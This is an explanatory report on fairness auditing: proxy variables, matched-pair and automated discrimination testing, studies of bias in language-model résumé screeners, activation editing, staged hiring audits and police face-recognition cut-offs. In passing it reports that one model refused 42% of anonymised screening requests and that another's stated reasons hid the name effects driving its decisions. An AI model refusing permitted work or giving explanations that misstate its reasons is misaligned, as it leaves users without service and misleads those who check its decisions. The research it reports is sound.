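Isley and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender, but a model could still identify gender with a score of 81.3%, down from 99.6%. The score fell to 61.7% when they used only 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as coursework and work experience, and almost none of the added bias affected the model's selections. But when they altered the labels to favour economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, the same method admitted weaker classes as the bias grew. The model had learned to give too much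 weight to degree subject, even though it was a legitimate measure.

The work should stop when the data contains strong proxies and a label that testers have reason to distrust, or when nobody can explain why a variable that reveals group membership is relevant to the decision. A strong proxy alone is not enough reason to stop. Income may be related to sex and still be relevant to a loan, and removing all information about group membership pushes a system towards equal selection rates even where qualifications differ.

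### Who chooses the target

Checks like these come too late if the auditor must accept the organisation's objective. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit that begins after an institution has fixed the objective "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They call this risk bias laundering, in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, passes its tests, and is presented to the public with an auditor's approval. They want audits to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. To examine how the problem was defined, an auditor would record which alternatives the organisation considered and why its label represents the goal.

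Their main example is the health-care algorithm, although they wrongly attribute the rise to 46.5% to a closer measure of need. The example can also be used to answer them, because Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by testing the prediction target. Coston makes such testing a formal step. The tester lists outcomes that the score may legitimately predict and one that it should not, such as race, and adjusts the score separately to fit each. The system passes if there is strong statistical evidence that it predicts every permitted outcome better than the forbidden one. If it keeps failing even with plenty of data, developers should reconsider what they are trying to predict before they adjust the model.

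Coston tried this on models that predicted law students' first-year grades from test scores and college grades. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The standard model passed for gender but not for race. Coston treats a failure as inconclusive, and the result for race is hard to interpret because 93% of the students were white. Always guessing "white" would rarely be wrong, so even a score unrelated to race could appear to predict it well.

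This test might not have helped with the health-care algorithm either. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and White patients' at the 50th, so the score was a poor guide to race. Researchers found the fault only when they compared cost with illness, and an auditor whose list of permitted outcomes contained only cost would have had no reason to make that comparison.

Testing the target therefore answers much of Ragnedda and Ruiu's objection, provided that the auditor is allowed to question the label and can obtain other measures of the goal. It does not settle what the goal should be. The hospital data can show that cost is a poor measure of illness, but not whether a care programme should prioritise the sickest patients over the largest savings. Ragnedda and Ruiu want the people affected to have a say in that choice before the system is used.

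## Testing the model on its own

After checking the training data and the label, a tester can run cases through the finished model and examine the output before any recruiter or loan officer acts on it. The tester can compare results between groups, submit matched pairs, or use a program to search for people whose result depends on their group. Some employers now screen résumés with language models. The same tests work on these models, but the results depend heavily on what else the employer puts in the prompt with the résumé.

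### Comparing rates between groups

The tester starts with stored cases that the model was not trained on, since a model can look better than it is on cases it has already seen. The tester then runs every case through the model, applies the cut-off the deployer plans to use, and counts the approvals in each group. These counts give selection rates and impact ratios, as well as error rates where outcomes are known.

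The tester should then repeat the count for combinations of groups. Suppose a lender tests a model on 500 men and 500 women from each of two groups, and it approves these shares:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Group B | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| All | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The impact ratio is 1 both between groups A and B and between men and women, but women in group A and men in group B are half as likely to get a loan as everyone else. *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) compares every combination of characteristics and uses the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates as the score, which here is 30 percentage points.

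Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, and some will contain too few people to give a reliable rate. Chen and colleagues describe two programs that help testers choose which subgroups to examine. TestSGD finds rules that pick out common subgroups, then makes small changes to real cases to create more test cases. FairVis sorts similar people into clusters and ranks the clusters by fairness score.

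Equal rates can still hide unequal treatment, as when a bank chooses carefully in one group and at random in the other.

### Matched pairs

A matched-pair test can detect whether a signal of group membership changes a model's decisions. The tester copies many stored cases, changes only that signal in each copy, runs both versions through the model, and records how often the decision changes and which group each change favours. The tester doesn't need to know what later happened to the applicants, so the test also works for rejected applicants.

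Testers can report either how often the decision changes within a pair or the average difference between groups. Suppose the decision changes in 120 of 1,000 pairs, 60 times in favour of group A and 60 times in favour of group B. The approval rates are equal, but group membership determined the result for 12% of applicants. Galhotra and colleagues report the 12%, which they call causal discrimination. Studies of language models usually report the difference in rates or average scores, which would be zero here. A small average difference in these studies therefore does not mean that group membership rarely affects the decision.

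The result also depends on which cases the tester uses. Galhotra and colleagues distinguish between all possible applicants and the applicants a bank actually gets. A model might treat people differently only if they have very large savings. A bank with no such customers could reasonably ignore this, but it would need to reconsider if it opened a branch in a richer area.

Testers also have to decide what else to change. The simplest test changes only the protected characteristic. Under a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, testers also change every detail that the characteristic affects. If a tester thinks a woman earns less than she would have as a man, the male version of her application should show a higher income. As Chen and colleagues point out, this requires knowing how the details affect one another, which is hard to establish. The simple test avoids that problem but doesn't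 detect when a model uses other details as proxies for the protected characteristic.

### Searching for pairs automatically

An application form with eight questions and ten possible answers to each can be filled in 100 million ways, too many to test. Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, the first program to generate tests for causal discrimination automatically. The tester supplies the questions and permitted answers. Themis fills in forms at random, changes the protected characteristic and counts how often the decision changes.

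Galhotra and colleagues tried their method on 20 pieces of decision software, 12 of which came from earlier work on avoiding discrimination. Some of the methods for removing discrimination failed badly. In the worst case, the decision depended on a protected characteristic for 98% of one set of inputs. They also proved that the measured share of inputs never falls as testers add characteristics. If the share for race alone exceeds the acceptable limit, testers don't need to test race and age together. Shortcuts like this cut the number of tests by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

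Random forms are inefficient when discrimination affects few people. Aequitas, which Udeshi and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a second phase that searches near the cases it has already found. In outline:

1. List the questions and permitted answers, and choose the protected characteristic.
2. Fill in a form at random.
3. Run the model once for each value of the protected characteristic, keeping the other answers the same. If the decision changes, save the form as a hit.
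4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget for random tests runs out.
5. Take a saved hit and change one of its other answers slightly.
6. Check the new form as in step 3, and save it if it is also a hit.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until the remaining budget runs out.

Suppose a model scores applicants from 1 to 100, subtracts 2 points for group B, and approves anyone whose final score is above 50. Group membership changes the decision only for applicants who start with 51 or 52 points. If randomly generated applications are spread evenly across the range, one in 50 will be such a case. If a tester instead starts from one of these cases and makes changes that move the starting score by one point, half of those changes will produce another such case.

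The second phase assumes that hits in real models are close together, so it is good at finding examples but useless for estimating how common they are. Only the random phase can provide that estimate, which covers all possible forms, including ones that no real person would submit.

Newer programs mostly improve the way the search moves. Chen and colleagues describe ADF and EIDIG, which use a neural network's gradients to move a form towards the point where the decision changes. Gradients indicate how much the output would change after a small change to each answer. Near that point, even a small effect of group membership can change the result. LIMI imitates the patterns in real data, so it should produce fewer unrealistic applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years' work experience.

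Other programs analyse the model's calculations. PyCT, the tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), runs a network on one input, records the calculations as formulas, and looks for a different value of the protected characteristic that would change the result. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) turns the search into an optimisation problem. Its method usually found more such cases in less time than an earlier tool, Fairify, and certified that two of the networks tested had none.

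*FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a tool that runs a two-phase search inside a programmer's code editor. The tool trains a small stand-in network on the programmer's data, searches that network for hits, and combines five measures into a score from 0 to 100. A hit therefore shows a problem in the stand-in, and the programmer still has to check whether the real model has the same problem. Themis is still in use, and *Fairness Invariants* (2026) uses a version of it to find hits in neural networks.

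A hit is strong evidence that the model uses the protected characteristic, because anyone with access can run the two forms again. Finding no hits is much weaker evidence unless the program has ruled out every possibility. A model that does not take the protected characteristic as an input will never produce a hit, however much it relies on proxies. According to *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025), the goal is to find as many discriminatory inputs as possible. That helps a programmer who needs examples to fix, but a regulator cannot tell from the number of hits how many real applicants the model has harmed.

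### How training conditions change the results

*Contexts Matter* (Du and Chen, 2024) reviewed 53 papers on fairness testing and found that 41 considered only one set of training conditions. Researchers usually assumed well-tuned model settings and training data free of selection and label bias, but few companies can count on all three conditions.

To find out how much this matters, Du and Chen ran Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG on 12 public data sets. They first created the ideal conditions, then changed one condition at a time in ten different ways. They varied nine model settings, such as the number of layers and the speed of learning. They varied selection bias by changing the mix of groups among people with the same label, and label bias by changing the share of favourable labels in each group. They ran every test 30 times and measured the share of generated forms that were hits.

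Three programs and 12 data sets gave 36 comparisons of each condition with the ideal conditions. Selection bias made the programs more successful at finding hits in 22 comparisons and label bias in 23, but untuned settings did so in only 15. Differences between the ten versions of each condition were also statistically significant for every program and data set.

The programs' ranking by how thoroughly their tests exercised the network also changed with the conditions. On the diabetes records, Aequitas came first under ideal conditions and last with untuned settings. Thoroughness also did not reliably predict how many hits the tests would find. When Du and Chen varied the label bias, tests that scored better on two common measures of coverage tended to find fewer hits, with correlations of −0.85 and −0.89.

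The share of hits depends on how often the model discriminates and how good the program is at finding examples. Biased labels could increase either one. Du and Chen found that biased data gave the programs clearer guidance, which supports the second explanation, but a model that learns from biased labels may also discriminate more. Their main comparisons use ranks and significance tests, so the study is better evidence that results change than of how much they change for real applicants. A bank should still repeat its tests whenever it retrains a model, and should not assume that the model with fewer hits is fairer.

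### Language models that screen résumés

The usual matched-pair test is to give a language model the same résumé under different names and ask whether to interview the candidate. In earlier studies, an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still work with prompts closer to those a real employer would write, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

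The study used 111 real résumés from information technology, with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. It tested four commercial models: GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash (a May 2025 preview). It also tested four open models, which anyone can download: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Gemma 3. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. The main results are averages over these four instructions.

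In the bare test, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added the employer's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. They left the anti-bias instructions in place, but Mistral's gap rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. For the commercial models, the gap depended on the combination of details in the prompt:

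| Prompt, always with an anti-bias instruction | Gap between Black and White candidates |
|---|---|
| Résumé only, yes or no answer | Close to zero |
| Meta's name and culture added, yes or no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| The same, but with reasons before the answer | None measurable |
| The same, with reasons and an instruction to accept only the top 10% | The gap returns |

Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the top-10% instruction, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test. Average gaps reached 12 points across the study, and gaps for some combinations of model, employer and instruction reached 15. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

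Gaps of this size can violate the four-fifths rule. Mistral accepted about 40% of candidates in the realistic test, so an 11-point gap means it accepted roughly 45% of Black candidates and 34% of White candidates, an impact ratio of about 0.76. In the bare test, it accepted about 87% of candidates, so a 2-point gap gives a ratio of about 0.98.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' stated reasons for mentions of race or gender and found none, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. In one example, its stated reason for recommending "Tamika Williams" was that her skills were transferable from government work. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, giving as one reason his lack of experience at modern technology companies.

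Removing names did not fully solve the problem either. The researchers took anonymous résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can also signal prestige or region, so this test isolates race less well than one that changes only the name.

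### Editing the model

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the model. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in a series of layers. The edit works as follows:

1. Give the model short, invented scenarios about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group.
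2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction in which the groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its activations to the midpoint along that direction and leave everything else unchanged.

Suppose the average position is 3 for one group and −1 for the other, so the midpoint is 1. The edit moves a résumé at 2.6 and a résumé at −0.5 to 1, so the next layer receives the same value for both along that direction. The full edit does this for race and gender, in every layer and for every piece of the text.

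The edit always cut the gaps in the open models to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. It also reduced the gaps linked to colleges, even though the researchers had calculated the directions from entirely different text. This supports the view that the models were inferring race from the colleges.

The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 0.5 points for Mistral and Gemma 2, but by 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma 3. In the bare test, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. In the realistic test, the smaller Gemma 3 accepted 67% of candidates after the edit, up from 53.5%, while Mistral accepted 33%, down from 40%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. But even with the largest gaps in the study, raising everyone to the level of the favoured group would add at most about 12 points, less than Gemma 3's rise of 13.5, so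 the edit probably also made Gemma 3 less strict. An employer would need to check the quality of the selected candidates as well as the gap between groups.

The edit requires access to a model's activations. An employer that rents a commercial model does not have that access, so the vendor would have to make the edit. The study is also limited as a model of hiring because it covered one occupation and two racial groups, and most prompts had no detailed job description.

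### Anti-bias instructions and name removal in 2026

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preference for women extends to Japan, where women hold about 11% of managerial positions. They converted 60 American résumés from finance and healthcare into the standard Japanese format and added 12 pairs of male and female first names. They then asked five models, in Japanese, to score the résumés from 1 to 10: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

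Women scored 0.16 points higher on average. The gap was largest in GPT-4o and too small in Llama to distinguish from chance. Telling the models to ignore names and gender reduced the overall gap only to 0.14, a change that could be due to chance. Whether such a gap changes who passes depends on how many candidates are close to the cut-off, which the study did not test.

Removing the names eliminated almost the entire gap, as expected, because the names were the only difference between the male and female versions. The result does not show that removing names would work for real résumés, which can reveal gender in other ways. GPT-4o refused 42% of requests after a privacy program replaced the name with a placeholder.

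In the test without names, the two versions of each prompt were identical. The scores still differed in 17% of pairs, even though the researchers had set the models to minimise randomness. A tester who counts changed results should therefore also submit identical pairs, to see how many changes are noise.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested two other changes to the prompt, asking models to explain their answers and telling them to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither reduced bias consistently. Asking for explanations also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. The work began as a 2024 thesis and covers older models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but its conclusion about instructions matches that of the newer studies.

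### Why the studies disagree about who benefits

Gerszberg and colleagues asked about hiring and pay separately. The models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumés, but most of them recommended lower pay for women. The largest gap was in consulting, where Mistral recommended 89 cents for women for every dollar it recommended for men. Across all industries, Mistral's gap was under 3 cents.

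The wording of the job advertisement can also change the direction of the bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) gave six small open models a job advertisement and a candidate profile that stated only the person's gender or race. The models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to that person.

| Wording of the advertisement | Women | Men |
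|---|---|---|
| Competitive, such as "dominant" and "decisive" | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Cooperative, such as "collaborative" and "supportive" | 7.53 | 7.11 |

Women scored higher than men with cooperative wording and slightly lower with competitive wording. When the researchers showed only the job title, wording made no significant difference, so the effect came from the description.

For race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi compared advertisements that welcomed under-represented groups with ones that asked for "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style". Black candidates averaged 8.45 and White candidates 7.16 with the inclusive wording, but 6.25 and 6.16 with the second wording. On average, the second wording only removed non-White candidates' advantage, although they describe this as a penalty for non-White candidates. Mistral was the exception, with non-White candidates 1.27 points behind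 White ones.

Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, found a gap in favour of White candidates when a model wrote summaries instead of making decisions. They created 250 résumés for social workers, gave each one a White, Black, Asian and Hispanic name in turn, and had five small models summarise them. Another language model, acting as hiring manager, then used the summaries to decide whom to interview.

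The usual quality score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, differed by no more than 0.02 between groups. A developer relying on that score could have called every model fair and chosen Llama 2 7B, which scored highest. But when the simulated manager used Llama's summaries, its interview rate was about 5% higher for White candidates than for Black or Hispanic ones. With Gemma 2 2B's summaries, the gap was below 2%. When Llama wrote its summaries without seeing names and the researchers added the names afterwards, the manager showed much less bias, so most of the bias probably came from the summaries.

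In one pair of summaries from the model Qwen 2, the one for "John Harris" was longer and more positive than the one for "Diego Hernandez" but had a lower quality score. Only Harris got an interview. Zollo and colleagues suggest comparing tone, length and mentions of job-related traits between groups. In their experiment, these measures identified the less fair models. A simulated manager may not behave like a real one, so the size of the gap is less informative than the fact that the quality score didn't detect it.

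| Study | Models and release years | Task | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (2022–23) | Decide on hiring and set pay | Women in hiring, men in pay for most models |
| Zollo and colleagues | Five small models, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B (2023–24) | Summarise a résumé | White candidates |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small, Gemma 2 and 3 (2024–25) | Decide on interviews | Black candidates and women |
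| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B (2024–26) | Score a résumé | Women |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Small versions of Llama 3.2, Mistral, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 3 and DeepSeek-R1 (2024–25) | Match a job to a person | Depends on the advertisement |

A common explanation for the preference for women and Black candidates is overcorrection. Developers train models not to disadvantage these groups, and the training may go too far. Hoffstedde and colleagues found the largest gaps in Western commercial models, which fits this explanation, but their study could not isolate the effect of training.

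Overcorrection cannot fully explain the results, because some of the same models favoured women in hiring and men in pay. The task probably matters as well. A yes or no decision about a named person looks like a discrimination test, and developers have probably trained models for such questions. Suggesting a salary or writing a summary looks less like one, so older stereotypes may affect the output. This would explain most of the table, but none of the studies tested it directly.

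The wording of the advertisement explains some of the remaining difference, though perhaps less for full résumés than for Kitahara and Yamaguchi's nearly empty profiles. When Karvonen and Marks removed every diversity-related phrase from Meta's description, the gaps stayed about the same.

Studies can also disagree because they test race and gender separately. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. A test of race alone would average these effects and might show little difference by race.

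An employer therefore cannot predict from published studies which group its system will favour. The newest model in the table is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and vendors have released others since, so the gap sizes may also be out of date. The safest approach is to run matched pairs with the actual model, prompt and advertisement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi recommend doing this for every advertisement before publication, and sending any that fail the four-fifths rule for revision or human review.

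### When the tester's choices decide the result

Developers also test language models by red teaming, which means trying to provoke offensive or discriminatory text. Zollo and colleagues tested four chatbots with 7,000 questions about women, 1,000 written by each of seven other language models. Llama 3 8B gave the most toxic answers across the whole set, but a developer who used only the questions from Mistral 7B would have concluded that it was the fairest of the four.

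The length of the conversation also affected the results. Gemma 2 9B seemed less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma 2 2B when each test consisted of a single question, but behaved worse when the question came up during a longer conversation about mathematics or health. Zollo and colleagues found that users can change how fair a model is by adjusting the settings that control how randomly it picks its words.

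This allows what they call d-hacking, in which a company runs or reports tests that make a discriminatory system look fair, intentionally or not. They recommend combining several sources of test questions and publishing the questions, code and models so that others can repeat the test. For a résumé screener, the published record should also include the full prompt and the model's exact version and settings, because a result may not hold if any of these changes.

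## Testing the whole decision process, including the people in it

A tester who has checked only the model doesn't know what happens to the applicants, because a recruiter may ignore the model's ranking or an analyst may decide beforehand who appears in the search. To test the whole decision process, the tester follows cases from the first step to the last and compares groups at each step, whether software or a person carries it out.

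### How small gaps multiply

Suppose an employer hires in four stages, and at each stage 50% of the remaining group A candidates and 45% of the remaining group B candidates pass.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio among those who reached the stage | Impact ratio among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 10,000 | 10,000 | | |
| Passed the software filter | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
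| Passed the recruiter's review | 2,500 | 2,025 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Passed the interview | 1,250 | 911 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Hired | 625 | 410 | 0.9 | 0.656 |

Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole fails it:

overall impact ratio = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ = 0.656

The process already fails after the third stage. Four equal stages would each need a ratio of about 0.946 to give an overall ratio of 0.8.

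The multiplication works only if each stage's ratio is computed among the people who reached that stage. The figures in the last column of the table use all applicants as the denominator, so they already include gaps from earlier stages. Multiplying those four figures would count those gaps again and give 0.35.

Gaps at different stages can also cancel out. If the ratio is 0.8 at one stage and 1.25 at the next, the overall ratio is 1, even though the group B applicants who lost out at the first stage are not the ones who gained at the second.

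A ratio of 1 at a late stage doesn't prove equal treatment either. If the software filter demands more of group B, the group B candidates who get through will be stronger on average and should do better at interview. Equal pass rates at the interview would then be a reason to suspect bias against group B at that stage. To check this, a tester needs to know how well qualified the remaining candidates are.

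### Seven stages in Barcelona

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed a real hiring process from end to end. Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers with the help of TalentClue, a commercial search platform. Its records from September 2017 to September 2022 contain about 497,000 entries, each of which pairs a candidate with a vacancy. The process has seven stages:

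1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and makes the final choice.

Overall, men and women seemed to do equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlisting rates were less even:

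| Entries compared | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

The gaps also varied by industry. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, an impact ratio of about 0.46. Women's share rose in healthcare and did not change significantly in 15 of the 20 sectors. Analysts and the platform also matched women to vacancies that paid €1,147 a year less on average than those matched to men, and there was a pay gap of this kind within 15 of the 20 sectors.

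Non-binary candidates were shortlisted at a rate of 3.51%, against 11.89% for men, a ratio of 0.295. They had only 285 entries and 10 shortlistings, where the men's rate would have given about 34. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the same person can appear in several entries, so the group may contain fewer than 285 people. Galdón-Clavell treats the result as indicative. The ratios for candidates from other EU countries (0.565) and from outside the EU (0.631), compared with Spanish candidates, need similar caution. The audit puts the non-EU group at 242 and reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of it to employers. That would be less than one person, so at least one of those figures must be wrong or refer to something else.

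The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Impact ratios cannot detect this absence because there are no candidates in the group to count. Older people may never have registered, employers' requirements and analysts' searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records when cleaning the data.

The overall hiring result is an outcome of the whole process, though Galdón-Clavell presents it as what a model-only audit would have found. No one tested TalentClue's model, because the vendor did not share how it works. The comparison also changes both stage and level of detail, since the reassuring overall figure is for hiring and the ratios in the table are for shortlisting. The hiring figure may also be incomplete, because the agency doesn't systematically collect what happens after the shortlist. The audit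 gives good evidence that testers should measure each stage and type of job, but not that the model would have passed a test.

The salary results probably cover only some of the vacancies, because men's overall shortlisting rate (11.89%) was higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands. The bands must leave out many entries, perhaps those with no stated salary.

The largest omission from the data is candidates' skills, experience and detailed qualifications, so the audit could not compare equally qualified men and women. It did have education levels, which showed that candidates in most of the higher education categories were shortlisted about 40% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because analysts thought them overqualified. Women made up 58% to 62% of several of those categories, but only 37% of candidates with a secondary certificate. Part of the gap between men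 and women may therefore come from a preference against overqualified candidates. That would still disadvantage women, but it would need a different remedy.

The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which would shrink the gap even if the process became no fairer. But if there were equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio rose from about 0.69 to 0.87, so the relative gap also narrowed. The audit cannot establish whether analysts changed how they worked or the mix of candidates and vacancies changed.

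The audit also couldn't establish whether the platform or the analysts had caused the disparities, although its 497,000 entries were enough to measure them precisely. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of who used those filters. It also didn't record the keywords, the profiles each search left out, or the analysts' reasons for rejecting people.

### The cut-off in police face recognition

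Even when the software is fixed, the organisation that uses it usually chooses the cut-off, so testers should try different cut-offs. In police face recognition, for example, the software compares a new image with stored photographs, gives each pair a similarity score, and reports pairs that score above the cut-off as possible matches. If police set the cut-off too high, they miss people they are looking for, and if they set it too low, they get matches to the wrong people.

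The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, has tested several systems at a range of cut-offs. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the laboratory's test of NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. About 400 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The laboratory then ran the video against about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, so that any match to a volunteer was false. In a separate run, it added the volunteers' own photographs to measure correct matches.

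| Cut-off | Correct matches | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

Black volunteers accounted for only 29% of the walks past the cameras. The imbalance in false matches was statistically significant at a cut-off of 0.56. It was not significant at 0.60, the software's default, so Mansfield judged the system equitable at that setting. Only six people were falsely matched at 0.60, however, and four of them were Black and none White, the same pattern as at the lower cut-offs. False matches were rare at 0.60, but the result does not show that they were equally common in each group.

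False alerts have also been rare in live use. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct at a cut-off of 0.6. The ten false alerts are too few to compare groups.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers software from Cognitec that police use to search the Police National Database for a face from, say, a security camera. The laboratory used photographs of the same volunteers. This table shows how often a search for someone who was not in the test database still returned a match:

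| Group | Cut-off 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *Correct matches, all groups* | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

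At 0.80, the false-match rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for White women. At 0.70, the ratio fell to about five, but the gap grew from 10 percentage points to 57. A tester who reported only the ratio would conclude that 0.70 was fairer, even though it produced false matches in most searches for Black women. Testers should report the rates themselves. The 5.5% rate for Black people at 0.80 also obscures the difference between women, at 9.9%, and men, at 0.4%.

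A strict cut-off moves the disparity from false matches to missed matches. At a cut-off of 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 97.9% of Asian people who were in the database, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people. A missed match hardly harms a suspect, but police also use these searches to identify missing people, and a missed match does harm them.

### Who is in the database

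The number of photographs on the watchlist matters as much as the cut-off, because each one is another chance of a false match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) applies a police guideline that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by should trigger a false alert. At a cut-off of 50 on the software's own scale, the estimated rate for Black women was 2.7 in 1,000 with a watchlist of 18,000 people and 0.27 in 1,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. The laboratory therefore judged the software at this cut-off equitable with the shorter list but inequitable with the longer one.

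The mix of people on the watchlist can change which group has the most false matches. Mansfield estimated false match rates for NeoFace at a cut-off of 0.56 with two imaginary watchlists. On a list of 10,000 that mirrored arrests in London, the rate was about 1 in 920 for Black women and 1 in 5,800 for White men. On a list of 1,000 that mirrored arrests in South Wales, White men had the highest rate, at 1 in 32,000, and the rate for Black women was below 1 in 100,000. The software usually confuses people of the same sex and ethnicity, so people are more likely to be falsely matched when the list includes many others from their group. Both sets of estimates rely on a small number of false matches.

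In a search of the national database, a false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, not the person in the new image. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the demographic mix of the people harmed at a cut-off of 0.70, assuming that the faces police searched for had the same mix as people arrested. It concluded that the mix of faces searched for can matter more than bias in the software, but its figures suggest that the software still matters a great deal. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests it used but 9% of the top false matches, and Asian men made up 7% of arrests but 27% of false matches. White men made up 69% of arrests but only 29% of false matches. The test database held equal numbers from each group, so the shares of false matches in the real one will differ.

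### Choosing a cut-off

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in the national database search in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

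That fall does not show how many useful leads the police lost, because the figures combine correct and false matches. In the laboratory's test, raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.90 eliminated false matches and lost only about 8% of correct ones. The loss would probably be greater with blurred images from security cameras. To judge the decision, the council would have needed to follow up a sample of matches at each setting and count how many were correct.

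The council and the Home Office would not say which cut-off is in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the police's setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches. The laboratory's results show rates that high only at cut-offs of about 0.80 or below, where the differences in false matches are large.

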